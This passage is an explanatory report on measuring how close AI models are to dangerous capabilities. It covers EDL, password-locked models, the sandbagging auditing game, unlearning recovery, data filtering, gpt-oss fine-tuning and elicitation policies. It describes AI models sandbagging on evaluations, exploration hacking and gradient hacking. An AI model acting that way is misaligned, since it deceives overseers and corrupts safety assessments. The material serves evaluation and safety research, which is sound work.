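Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i before the model trains on it, and L is the average loss on new test examples after training. The remainder is the information the model absorbed and can use on new questions.

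In a hypothetical example, a model answers yes-or-no questions on two subjects. Its loss starts at 1 bit on both, so an ordinary test would show it guessing. Fine-tuning lowers the loss to 0.1 bits on both, although the model already had the skill it needed for one subject and had to be taught the other.

- For the latent skill, the evaluator uses four examples, with losses of 1.0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. They add up to 1.3 bits. Four new answers would cost the trained model 0.4 bits, so the EDL is 0.9 bits.
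- For the taught skill, she uses 1,000 examples, with an average loss of 0.7 bits. They add up to 700 bits. A thousand new answers would cost the trained model 100 bits, so the EDL is 600 bits.

Both skills have the same starting and final scores, but the taught skill took more than 600 times as much information. The number of examples alone doesn't explain this difference. If the evaluator had used 1,000 examples for the latent skill and the loss had stayed at 0.1 after the first one, the EDL would still have been 0.9 bits.

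### Random answers, decisive examples and new formats

Donoway and colleagues explain the measure with several simplified cases. In one, a coin toss decides each of 1,000 yes-or-no answers. Sending these answers takes about 1,000 bits, and sending 1,000 new ones after training would take the same, so the EDL is about zero. The model may memorise the answers if it goes through them many times, but the sum includes only its first encounter with each, and memorising them does not help with new questions. If training makes the model overconfident about new questions, the EDL can be negative.

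One example can be enough to show a model which type of reply an evaluator wants. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reasonably reply with the number, a description of the problem or an equivalent expression such as 2 × 2. If four such types of reply are equally likely and the model can produce all of them, identifying the right one takes 2 bits of information, since log₂ 4 = 2. The number of bits depends on the number of alternatives, not on how hard the skill is. Choosing among four equally likely ways to discuss advanced chemistry would also take 2 bits, if the model could already do all four.

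A yes-or-no answer supplies at most 1 bit of information on average, though a single answer can supply more. Suppose that 1,024 rules are equally likely and only one predicts a "yes" answer to a particular question. A "yes" would identify the rule and remove 10 bits of uncertainty, but the chance of that answer is only 1 in 1,024. Donoway and colleagues therefore cap an example's expected contribution to EDL at the uncertainty of its answer, even when the example eliminates many possible rules.

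Learning a new skill often requires many separate pieces of knowledge. If a task depends on 100 facts and each example reveals one at random, it takes about 519 examples on average to see them all. The model can't predict answers about facts it hasn't seen, so the benefit of each additional example may grow as the set nears completion. After that, examples are mostly redundant. The EDL per example should therefore rise before it falls for a new skill, but fall from the start for a latent one.

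The format of the answers can obscure this difference. If every training answer begins with "The answer is", the model gives the phrase a low probability at first but learns it almost immediately. This produces a burst of absorbed information and then a fall, even if the model has learned nothing about the subject. Donoway and colleagues recommend calculating the loss only on the part of the output that contains the answer.

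### Experiments with known histories

*Bits That Count* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tests EDL on several model families and on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. It reports that eliciting a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for the model to reach a large share of its maximum performance.

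Unless experimenters know which skills were latent, "latent" may only be a name for skills that models learn quickly. Donoway and colleagues describe companion experiments that address this problem by controlling what the model knew beforehand. When researchers first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication with operator symbols, the information it needed for the target task fell by a factor of about 10 to 100, and the pattern of EDL changed from the one expected of a taught skill to the one expected of a latent skill. When they shuffled the training answers at random, EDL fell almost to zero.

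These experiments are good evidence that EDL responds to prior knowledge, but weaker evidence about a skill when nobody knows whether the model had already learned it. If a few examples led a model to combine existing abilities in a new way, the EDL would be small even though the complete skill was new. The EDL would still be a reasonable measure of distance, but it would not show that the skill was already in the weights.

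The companion experiments also connect bits to parameter counts. Limited training falls behind full fine-tuning once each trainable parameter has to hold too much information. Donoway and colleagues put the threshold at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for latent skills and at 1 bit or more for taught ones. At those thresholds, the invented latent skill would need 9 to 90 trainable parameters and the taught one up to about 600. The ratio between the two skills is therefore much smaller in parameters than in bits. Donoway and colleagues stress that the thresholds are empirical and that no theory yet explains them.

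### Different training, different distances

Changing the training procedure can change the distance even if the original model stays the same. In the invented example, the loss on the latent skill fell from 1.0 to 0.1 after one example. With a lower learning rate, which makes smaller adjustments to the weights, the loss might fall by only 0.1 per example and reach 0.1 on the tenth. The losses would add up to 5.5 bits, and the EDL would be 4.5 bits instead of 0.9.

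Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence as desirable, because some training methods extract information more efficiently than others. They recommend using the same method for every model or task in a comparison. That makes the comparison fair, but an attacker can use a better method, so the evaluator's figure may overestimate the attacker's distance to the capability.

If a training run fails and the loss stays at its starting value of 1 bit, the EDL is zero, which is lower than the 0.9 bits for the latent skill. An evaluator who looked only at EDL would conclude that the skill the model failed to learn was the closest. Evaluators therefore have to read EDL together with the improvement in performance. They also have to do this for a skill that the model shows before training, which also has an EDL near zero because there is nothing left to absorb.

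The choice of test questions matters as much as the training method. Suppose a model learns a dangerous skill that lowers its loss by 1 bit on the questions that require it. If those questions make up 1% of the test set, the average improvement is only 0.01 bits per question, which an evaluator could easily miss. A broad science test may therefore give a reassuring result even when the model has a narrow but serious capability. To detect it, the evaluator would need a separate test set of only the relevant questions.

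EDL also applies only to supervised fine-tuning so far, and Donoway and colleagues say that extending it to reinforcement learning would take more work. This omission is important because reinforcement learning is where researchers disagree most about whether training uncovers or creates skills, and because Morris and colleagues found it much more effective than supervised fine-tuning when few parameters could change.

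### The need for successful examples

All of these methods need a way to show the model what counts as success. Soft prompts and EDL use text with correct continuations or answers. Parameter counts can use demonstrations or a program that rewards correct results. Such data are plentiful for school mathematics. But for a dangerous capability, the evaluator may need experts to write the examples, and the collection could be hazardous if it leaked.

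If the demonstrations are poor, fine-tuning may fail to bring out the skill, as Greenblatt and Roger warned, and the measured distance will be too large. For a task that no person or model has yet completed, there may be no demonstrations. Training with a reward program doesn't require them, but it works only if the model sometimes earns a reward.

Kane and colleagues found that related examples can sometimes substitute for exact ones. One of their test models had a hidden scepticism towards particular laws on AI. They trained it on responses that dismissed internal safety checks and favoured rapid deployment, and it learned these more readily than a version without the hidden attitude. The researchers don't know how similar the examples have to be. An attitude may also carry over between topics more easily than a technical skill, since a related example of a skill might leave out the essential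 step.

### Small changes that are hard to find

A capability can be a small distance away and still be hard for an attacker to reach, because a change can be short to write down but hard to find. Suppose someone hides a model's skill behind a 40-bit password, as in the password-locked models that Greenblatt and Roger built. An attacker who knows the password needs only five bytes to unlock the skill, but one who has to guess it may need about a trillion attempts.

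The 13-parameter result is a milder example. The final change took up only 26 bytes, but one training run went through 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts at each problem per pass, or 90,000 attempted solutions. Morris and colleagues also tried seven learning rates with three random seeds each, which took 21 runs for a single update size. Soft prompts require a similar search. Nordby trained on about 30 million tokens for the repetition task, in which four vectors were enough for a one-token string. All of this ran on one consumer graphics card, so the search took little compute for a tiny model, but the number of vectors doesn't show how much compute the same search would take for a much larger one.

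Conversely, a taught skill may take thousands of bits, but if someone has published a good training set, an attacker can cheaply fine-tune an open-weight model on it. Access also matters, because a customer of a closed model usually cannot insert arbitrary vectors or choose which weights to train, so she cannot use even a very short soft prompt.

Small changes are most worrying once somebody has found them, because anyone else with the same weights can then easily copy 13 numbers or a short soft prompt without repeating the search. For an open-weight model, the developer should therefore consider what the most capable group could discover and share, as well as what a typical user could find alone. Both are hard to estimate from the size of the change in bits or parameters. Compute-equivalent gain expresses an improvement as the extra training computation that would produce the same benefit.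 This is closer to a measure of effort, but it reflects how much an enhancement helps rather than how hard it is to find.

### From small models to frontier models

None of the experiments described here measured a dangerous capability in a frontier model (one of the most advanced available). Nordby's largest model had 1.1 billion parameters, and the companion experiments on EDL used models with up to 14 billion. Kane and colleagues used models with up to 35 billion parameters, but tested behaviours such as expressions of distress and false claims about code. *Bits That Count* used ordinary academic tasks.

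Developers have the access needed to go further. They can record the loss on each example during fine-tuning they would do anyway, and several of the researchers behind EDL work at Anthropic. Outside evaluators usually have less access, since a fine-tuning service may not let them choose which parameters to train. Kane and colleagues suggest that companies could modify these services to allow such tests without releasing the weights.

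A useful measurement would need reference points in the same model. The evaluator could measure one skill that she knows the model has but rarely shows, and another that she has good reason to think it lacks, then see which the dangerous skill resembles under the same training. She would still have to choose the threshold herself, because researchers have not established a number of vectors, parameters or bits below which a dangerous capability should count as proximate.

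## When a model fails a test, is the capability missing or suppressed?

A measured distance shows how much work it took to raise a model's score, but not why the score was low. When a model finds only 2 flaws in 100 programs, there are at least five possible causes, and several may apply at once.

| Cause | What happened | How far away the skill usually is |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | The evaluator used a poor prompt, harness or budget | Close, for anyone who tries harder |
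| Refusal | The model declined because its developer trained it to | Close, for anyone who can get around the refusal |
| Sandbagging | The model deliberately did worse than it could | Close, but the evaluator may not know it is there |
| Attempted unlearning | The developer trained the model to lose certain knowledge | Often close, because the knowledge may still be in the weights |
| Never having learned | The model's training never gave it the skill | Distant, unless someone supplies what is missing |

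An evaluator can usually recognise a refusal, because the response contains no attempt at the task, and can then test a helpful-only version of the model. Sandbagging and unlearning are harder to recognise because the model may give plausible wrong answers, as would a model that never learned the material.

Training can also accidentally replace one cause of failure with another. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, warn that shallow unlearning could leave a model concealing a skill it still has. Training that penalises only explicit refusals could have the same effect if the model learns to do the task badly instead of declining, so a refusal rate of zero doesn't show that a model is doing its best.

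### Password-locked models

To test whether an elicitation method can recover a hidden skill, researchers need a model that is known to have one. In 2024, Greenblatt and Roger made such models by fine-tuning them to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password showed how much performance a method should recover, and the researchers then tried to reach that score without the password.

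Under one definition, a model *exhibits* a capability if it performs well on representative inputs, and *possesses* it if some reasonable prompt would lead it to do so. A prompt that asks for a professional translation from French is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not, because it supplies part of the skill. A password-locked model possesses the locked capability without exhibiting it. This definition of possession excludes anything a model could do only after light fine-tuning, so it suits customers who can only prompt the model better than people who have the weights.

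The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters. In the programming task, a DeepSeek model imitated Pythia-1B, which is about a seventh of its size, whenever the password was missing. A single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, recovery took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer is less informative and easier to memorise. On a task that involved explaining mistakes in code, training on reference answers never brought the model's score close to its score with the password.

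Poor demonstrations limited how much capability the researchers could recover, no matter how many they used. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model outperformed Llama 7B but often scored far below what it achieved with the password. Greenblatt and Roger point out that this weakens the conclusions of some real evaluations, such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for weapons-related and cyber skills, which fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

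Unlocking one subject often unlocked others. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics restored performance in the other branches, and unlocking transferred substantially between subjects even when each had its own password. This helps an evaluator who can't write examples of every dangerous task. But training on a subject that the researchers had never locked did little to unlock the locked ones. The evaluator therefore needs examples of tasks on which the model's capability is actually suppressed, and she may not know which tasks those are.

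Sometimes an evaluator can recognise a correct answer but has nobody who can write one. Greenblatt and Roger tested this case by training password-locked models with reinforcement learning, using only feedback on whether each answer was right. The training recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and code criticism, as long as the locked model sometimes succeeded without the password. In mathematics, the locked model imitated Pythia-1B and gave so few correct answers that training had little to reward. The same problem would arise with a model that sandbagged by failing every time.

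A lock added by fine-tuning may be unusually shallow, so the researchers also trained tiny models with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many demonstrations, which was still a small number.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses a password-locked model and a *circuit-broken* one. The password-locked model has learned to give wrong answers when the password is missing. The circuit-broken model has had further training that also changes its internal activity when the password is missing, on the assumption that this makes the skill harder to recover. The researchers could still recover part of the suppressed skill in their locked models, without demonstrations or training, by writing the opening of the response themselves.

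### Finding the sandbagger

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, set up a game in which the evaluators, unlike the researchers in the experiments above, did not already know whether a model was hiding something. A red team prepared five large models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that the red team hoped would look suspicious. A blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

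At first, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It missed one of the two sandbaggers, Cedar, and flagged all three benign models. The sandbaggers had learned to imitate the outputs of a real weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. The probes pointed strongly to Cedar, but they also reacted to the double negatives in a benign model, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

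In the next phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It fine-tuned each model on a single correct solution to a problem from the relevant test. This always raised Cedar's performance above its level with the password, and the team confidently identified it as a sandbagger. The other sandbagger, Oak, underperformed only on a set of hacking exercises. The team did not have time to set up training on tasks that involve tools, such as these, so it never did the fine-tuning that would have exposed Oak, and it classified Oak as benign.

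After the game, the researchers found that one demonstration would have raised Oak's score on those exercises by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. Most of the gain from training was therefore not capability that the password would have unlocked. Training also improved benign models, in one case by 10 points on a test of advanced science questions. The blue team misjudged three of the five models, even though its method reliably removes this kind of sandbagging.

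Removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it, and removal is enough for a developer who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be. She needs to detect it if she also has to decide whether the model is deceiving her, because deception would cast doubt on the model's other results.

Oak's results depended heavily on the choice of training examples. Training it on a reasoning problem raised its score on that test by 7% but did not improve its hacking score. Cedar sandbagged (deliberately underperformed) on many tests, and training it on a science question also raised its hacking score by 17%. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests brought refusals close to zero but did not recover the hidden skills, so a "helpful-only" model, which is trained not to refuse, may still be sandbagging.

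The researchers also added random noise to the weights, hoping to disrupt whatever was suppressing performance. When a model was sandbagging on a task, its best score with noise was on average about 9% higher than its normal score, compared with 4% when it was not sandbagging. The effect was too inconsistent to identify which models were sandbagging.

The single-demonstration successes come from only two sandbagging models in the final game, both built from the same Llama model. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than a model that sandbags because of its own goals. Password-locked models may also be harder to detect in one respect, because the red team trained the behaviour in directly and the models did not need to reason about it in text that an evaluator could read.

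### When fine-tuning removes sandbagging

Redwood Research separates human-bounding elicitation, which concerns what people could get from a model, from generalization-bounding elicitation, which concerns what the model might do in deployment. Sandbagging shows why. A model that performs badly whenever it recognises a test might reveal little to a hard-working red team, then use its full skill in deployment without being asked. To bound that risk, the developer has to build a version of the model that is at least as dangerous in the test as the real one could be in deployment.

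The easiest approach is to prompt a helpful-only model. Redwood Research argues that this works if the model's underperformance is spread over many tasks. A general aversion to harmful requests, for example, would probably also appear during helpful-only training, which could then remove it. But a sandbagging model may underperform only on the few tests that matter most, as Oak did.

The alternative is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself. Redwood Research's argument that this removes sandbagging has three premises:

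- If the model would sandbag on the test tasks, it also sandbags on the training tasks.
- The training signal penalises the model for underperforming.
- When the signal penalises underperformance, training removes it.

A small set of training tasks may not include any on which the model sandbags. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly chooses five for training. If the model sandbags only on a task about colluding with other models, and that task ends up in the test set, the training doesn't address the sandbagging. Collecting more tasks would help, but developers may also deliberately keep the training and test sets different so that training doesn't teach the skill they want to measure.

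Even when the training and test tasks are identical, supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to continue text that somebody else wrote, while in the test it continues its own. A model that can tell the difference could imitate the demonstrations faithfully during training and still underperform when it generates a whole answer. Redwood Research suggests mixing human and model text irregularly within each demonstration, so that the model can't predict which kind comes next.

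The training signal may also fail to penalise underperformance. If the best human demonstration is worse than what the model could do, training the model to imitate it won't reveal the model's limits. Greenblatt and Roger's results with Llama 7B are a small example. Humans can compensate for a while by spending a week on an answer that a model produces in five minutes, but a model's best strategy may not resemble a human one. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human participants did, so training an agent to work like a person might make it perform worse.

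The last premise has the best experimental support. Teaching a model not to sandbag is a simple change, much like teaching it not to refuse, and a single demonstration was often enough in password-locked models. But Redwood Research lists several ways training could fail to remove sandbagging. If a model sandbags on one task in 1,000, failing that task completely lowers its average score by only 0.1 points, so there is little training pressure to correct it. In reinforcement learning, a model might *exploration hack*, which means avoiding a successful strategy so that it is never rewarded. Human overseers may be able to prevent this by telling the model which strategies to try.

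Researchers have also speculated about *gradient hacking*, in which a model deliberately interferes with how training changes its weights. This would probably require very advanced skills, and developers might be able to disrupt it by adding noise or training only parts of the model. Redwood Research is more worried about ordinary failures, such as too few demonstrations.

If a model sandbags on many tasks, developers are likely to train the behaviour away while trying to improve the model, and if it sandbags on only a few, its scores may look suspiciously uneven. Redwood Research regards this as evidence that sandbagging may be difficult. However, the auditing game weakens the point about uneven scores, because Oak lost 13 points on a single set of exercises and escaped detection.

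When Redwood Research published its analysis, its author thought that prompting a helpful-only model would be enough, because the models of the time were not yet capable of targeted sandbagging. By December 2025, Taylor and colleagues thought the most advanced models already had many of the prerequisites, including the ability to behave differently under evaluation and to imitate weaker systems.

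Developers now assess some of these prerequisites directly. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview covers opaque reasoning, secret keeping and the risks of sandbagging in its section on relevant capabilities. A model that cannot plan without writing its plan in readable text, or cannot keep a secret for long, would struggle to sandbag consistently. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too weak at deception to invalidate the company's evidence. But according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" in its next risk report, in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

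More testing can't fully establish that a model is too weak at deception to hide a capability, because a model that was good at deception could underperform on the deception test too. Redwood Research describes this as a recursive problem. Evidence from outside the test, such as the performance of earlier models and records of the model's behavior during training, can make such underperformance less likely but can't rule it out.

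### Two zeros for gpt-oss

Developers also suppress capabilities on purpose, and then need to know how much distance their safeguards have put between the model and those capabilities. The question is most pressing for open-weight models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity before the company released its weights in 2025. In this human-bounding elicitation, the researchers took the role of an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

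The released model scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats and on simulated networks that it had to attack. It scored zero on the biology questions because it refused to answer them. A further stage of reinforcement learning brought its refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to zero while preserving its general ability. With training in biology as well, it passed the approximate expert baseline of 20% on the long-form questions. Specialised training did not raise its score on the simulated networks above zero unless the researchers also gave it hints. The model had never refused those tasks, but it gave up on promising approaches too soon, managed its time badly and struggled with its tools.

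| Area | Main obstacle before fine-tuning | Result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Refusals, and limited skill at using a web browser for research | Large gains on several tests, but still below human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols |
| Cybersecurity | Weakness at long tasks in general | A small gain on professional-level hacking exercises, within the margin of error |

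The researchers tried other ways to improve the hacking results, including supervised fine-tuning and choosing the best of several proposed actions, but none added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be feasible in private but would probably deter an attacker on a live network.

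Wallace and colleagues compared the results with those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its High capability threshold. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss was one point better than o3 on one test and worse on the others. It was also close to the best open-weight models then available. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High capability in either area.

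That verdict depends on how well the researchers simulated an attacker. They acknowledge that their training data were fairly small, their scaffolding was simple, and further training on the documents they had filtered out might have produced larger gains. They did not fine-tune the rival open models in the same way, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those already were. They also caution against relying only on comparisons with existing models, since small increases in risk could add up to a large one over many releases.

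For gpt-oss, then, refusal training added very little distance for anyone who could fine-tune the model, but more for someone who could only prompt it. The cyber capability was distant because the model lacked skill, not because of a safeguard.

### Knowledge that survives unlearning

Unlearning is supposed to go further than refusal training by removing dangerous knowledge from the weights. A researcher might test this by retraining the model on the unlearned material and seeing how quickly the knowledge returns. But fast recovery is hard to interpret, because the retraining might have taught the model the material again.

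*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) avoids this problem by using facts that have little to do with one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events. Deeb and Roger had a model unlearn all of the facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. Knowing the date of one event is little help in guessing the date of another, so if the retrained model could answer the test questions, the answers must have remained in its weights after the unlearning.

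They also give an exact definition of successful removal. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, θ the weights before unlearning, and U(θ) the weights afterwards. Unlearning has removed the answer if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, the weights after unlearning should give no clue to the answer. If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, they should not be predictably different.

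Nobody can calculate this quantity directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it from the test questions:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

They tested three unlearning methods, mainly on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Each run retrained the unlearned model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. Most of the knowledge from the model's original training was still there. The recovery rate for this knowledge was at least 88% with every method, provided that the unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other abilities. At a rate of 88%, a model that originally scored 80% on questions with four options would recover to about 70%. A model that had lost the facts would score about 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 31%.

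This method distinguishes uncovering a capability from teaching it better than fine-tuning usually does, but it requires independent facts. Deeb and Roger had to filter an existing set of questions about hazardous knowledge because some tested skills and others relied on the same information. A skill such as finding software flaws doesn't divide into unrelated pieces, so practice on one kind of flaw could teach a model something about another.

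They also found that unlearning appeared more robust for made-up birthdays they had taught a model by fine-tuning than for knowledge from its original training. Tests that use newly taught facts may therefore make an unlearning method look better than it is.

An attacker may be able to recover unlearned knowledge without the forgotten material. Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested two unlearning methods and found that rephrasing the questions, or including five worked examples in the prompt, could raise accuracy on the supposedly forgotten subject more than tenfold. Training on unrelated data restored almost all of the original performance. An ordinary customer could therefore sometimes recover the knowledge through prompting, and a company could restore it by accident while fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose.

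*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) examined six unlearning methods and found that they tended either to leave the knowledge recoverable, sometimes just by emphasising keywords in the prompt, or to damage the model much more widely. A developer who accepts more damage can make the knowledge harder to reach, but people may then have little reason to use the model.

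### Models that never read the material

Developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data instead of trying to remove it from a trained model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the main training set. A more selective version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier that could restore the harmless ones. Both versions deliberately erred toward removing too much.

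The filtered models did poorly on questions used as a harmless proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge for up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Earlier such safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

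This is strong evidence that the knowledge was missing, not just suppressed. But the models have only been shown to resist attacks of a limited size. Their original training used 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the attack, so an attacker with far more resources might get further. The models were also small. An unfiltered one answered about half of the four-option questions correctly, when guessing would earn 25%. A large modern model would have more knowledge to keep out, and might be able to work out some missing facts from the rest of what it knows.

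Partial filtering may not achieve much. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from the training data of gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology-related data sets. Yet Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. Half as many documents on a subject may still repeat most of the important facts several times. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the subject almost entirely.

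The filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody put it in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. Filtering had removed particular knowledge but not the general ability to read a document and answer questions about it. The capability was therefore close for someone who already had the right documents, but distant for someone who had only the weights and would have to retrain the model.

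A single figure for the distance to a capability can therefore be badly misleading. The filtered models would have looked very safe to an evaluator who only fine-tuned them, and much less safe to one who only gave them a search tool. The two routes also suit different attackers. Someone who can find and recognise the right documents may already know much of what the model would tell her, though the model could still save her time or explain what she doesn't understand.

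Different safeguards can block different routes to a dangerous capability. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models to scramble their internal processing of harmful material, a form of circuit breaking. They found that this made it harder for the models to use dangerous documents in the prompt, while filtering protected against the fine-tuning that usually defeats circuit breaking. But none of the defences they tested, alone or together, withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the documents. An evaluator who tried each route separately would have missed that weakness.

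## How do developers and regulators draw the line?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can combine fine-tuning with dangerous documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did, but a customer who can only type prompts cannot. Before evaluators can call a capability proximate, they have to decide which of these users to plan for and how much time, money and skill those users have. The written answers of evaluation organisations, developers and governments differ. Most agree that testing a model exactly as its developer releases it is not enough, but they disagree about how much further evaluators should go.

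### Failures that more work would fix

METR's guidelines for capability elicitation aim for a score that represents what people could get from a model with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". METR gives three reasons for not testing only the unmodified model. First, people may fine-tune the model if the developer releases the weights, a thief takes them or an employee misuses them. Second, even if the weights are secure, it is hard to put an upper limit on what many users will achieve with clever prompts and tools. Third, an outside evaluator may suspect that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the particular test tasks while keeping most of the skill, which is harder to hide if the evaluator tries to raise the score.

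The evaluator does not have to do everything a real user might do. The guidelines support an example protocol that METR (2024) designed for a small team with a few million dollars. METR wanted the protocol to avoid being "overly conservative". The evaluator begins with basic elicitation, which means fine-tuning the model to follow instructions, use tools and work as an agent, giving it the best scaffold available, and using whichever version performs best. She then reads the remaining failures and judges which ones further work would remove.

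METR calls a failure *spurious* if it has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are refusing the task, missing part of the instructions because a bug cut them off, and submitting an answer unchecked with plenty of tokens left. A *real* failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. In a *tradeoff*, the fix is easy for one task but may cause trouble on others. For example, an agent that runs out of tokens because it checks every step too carefully could work faster, but it might then make mistakes on other tasks.

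A spurious failure of behaviour should be a mistake that the model makes repeatedly and that an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct. METR applies a similar test to missing knowledge. The failure is spurious if adding the same general advice to every prompt would solve the problem, but real if each task needs its own hint, because the evaluator would then be supplying part of the skill.

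The evaluator first improves the agent on a set of practice tasks, then runs it on separate test tasks. If a spurious failure appears in the test, she either fixes the problem and runs the task again or counts the run as a success. She leaves real failures as they are, if she made a good-faith effort to fix such problems during practice. She can either correct tradeoffs in the test or work on them during practice and accept the ones that remain.

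Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on which failures the evaluator counts as successes. Suppose the threshold is 20 and a model finds the flaw in 9 of 100 programs. Of the 91 failures, 6 are refusals, 8 are runs that used up their tokens on excessive checking, and 77 are reasoning errors. If the evaluator counts the refusals as successes, the score is 15, still below the threshold. If she also counts the runs that used up their tokens, the score is 23 and the model crosses it.

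METR adds checks against mistakes and cheating. Failure on easy tasks may mean that the elicitation was poor, while a much higher score on the practice tasks than on the test tasks may mean that the evaluators fitted the agent too closely to them. If the evaluators' decisions to exclude or repeat runs lower the score significantly, METR regards that as evidence of gaming. At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that their safety margin is sufficient. Another team can test the first claim by trying to beat the score.

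METR tried to estimate the margin in its 2024 tests of GPT-4 agents. It wants the margin to cover both improvements the developer makes before the next evaluation and work by outsiders who have stolen the weights.

METR describes its recommendations as informed guesses, because it had not carried out a full evaluation this way or confirmed that the three kinds of failure behave as expected. One of its examples of a real failure is difficulty compressing everything an agent needs on a long task into the text it can read at once. Yet compaction, together with retained reasoning, later nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on puzzle games. An evaluator could reasonably have classed those failures as real, but would have overestimated how far the model was from the capability.

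### Matching the effort to an attacker

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* focuses more on making experiments comparable than on producing a single verdict. Its checklist covers choosing a baseline, running a pilot study, protecting against leaked test answers, and reporting techniques that did not help. It also covers elicitation itself, such as fixing egregious failures, using tools properly, and trying all the promising prompts.

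UK AISI also uses elicitation to represent attackers who differ in their technical ability to apply elicitation methods, their expertise to write good prompts and judge the answers, and the computing power they can afford. One model can therefore have several relevant scores. For example, an expert may spot the right answer among 100 attempts when a novice would not.

The institute names prompts, tools, selection among several answers, scaffolds and groups of cooperating agents as methods, but not fine-tuning. This list reasonably describes what customers can do with a closed model that has no fine-tuning service, but it would understate what people could do with an open-weight model. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training computation would have. It also hopes that such experiments can help forecast later models. If they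 can, a capability that today takes a skilled team and an elaborate scaffold would be an early warning that a future model may do the same in response to a simple request.

### Company frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published account of which dangerous capabilities it looks for and what it will do if a model has them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed.

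Anthropic originally promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for improvements in method) and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. In October 2024, it replaced the three-month interval with six months' worth of accumulated improvements. This version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model with its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

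To establish that distance, Anthropic's researchers had to show that, even with enough resources to stand in for "realistic attackers", they could not get sufficiently useful results from the model. They had to assume that jailbreaks and theft of the weights were possible, so they tested models without the training that makes them refuse. They also considered what an attacker might gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting, and informally forecast how much results would improve before the next full round of tests. Anthropic could judge for itself what counted as "sufficiently" useful, and therefore how large the gap had to be.

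Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Between then and July, it also revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, centres on a safety roadmap and periodic Risk Reports, with provisions for external review, and covers the old safety levels in an appendix. The distance to a threshold is now one part of a broader written argument about risk. Outside reviewers can examine more of the reasoning, but it is harder to show that the company failed a fixed test. GovAI thinks that honesty about constraints is better, on balance, than commitments a company won't follow in practice.

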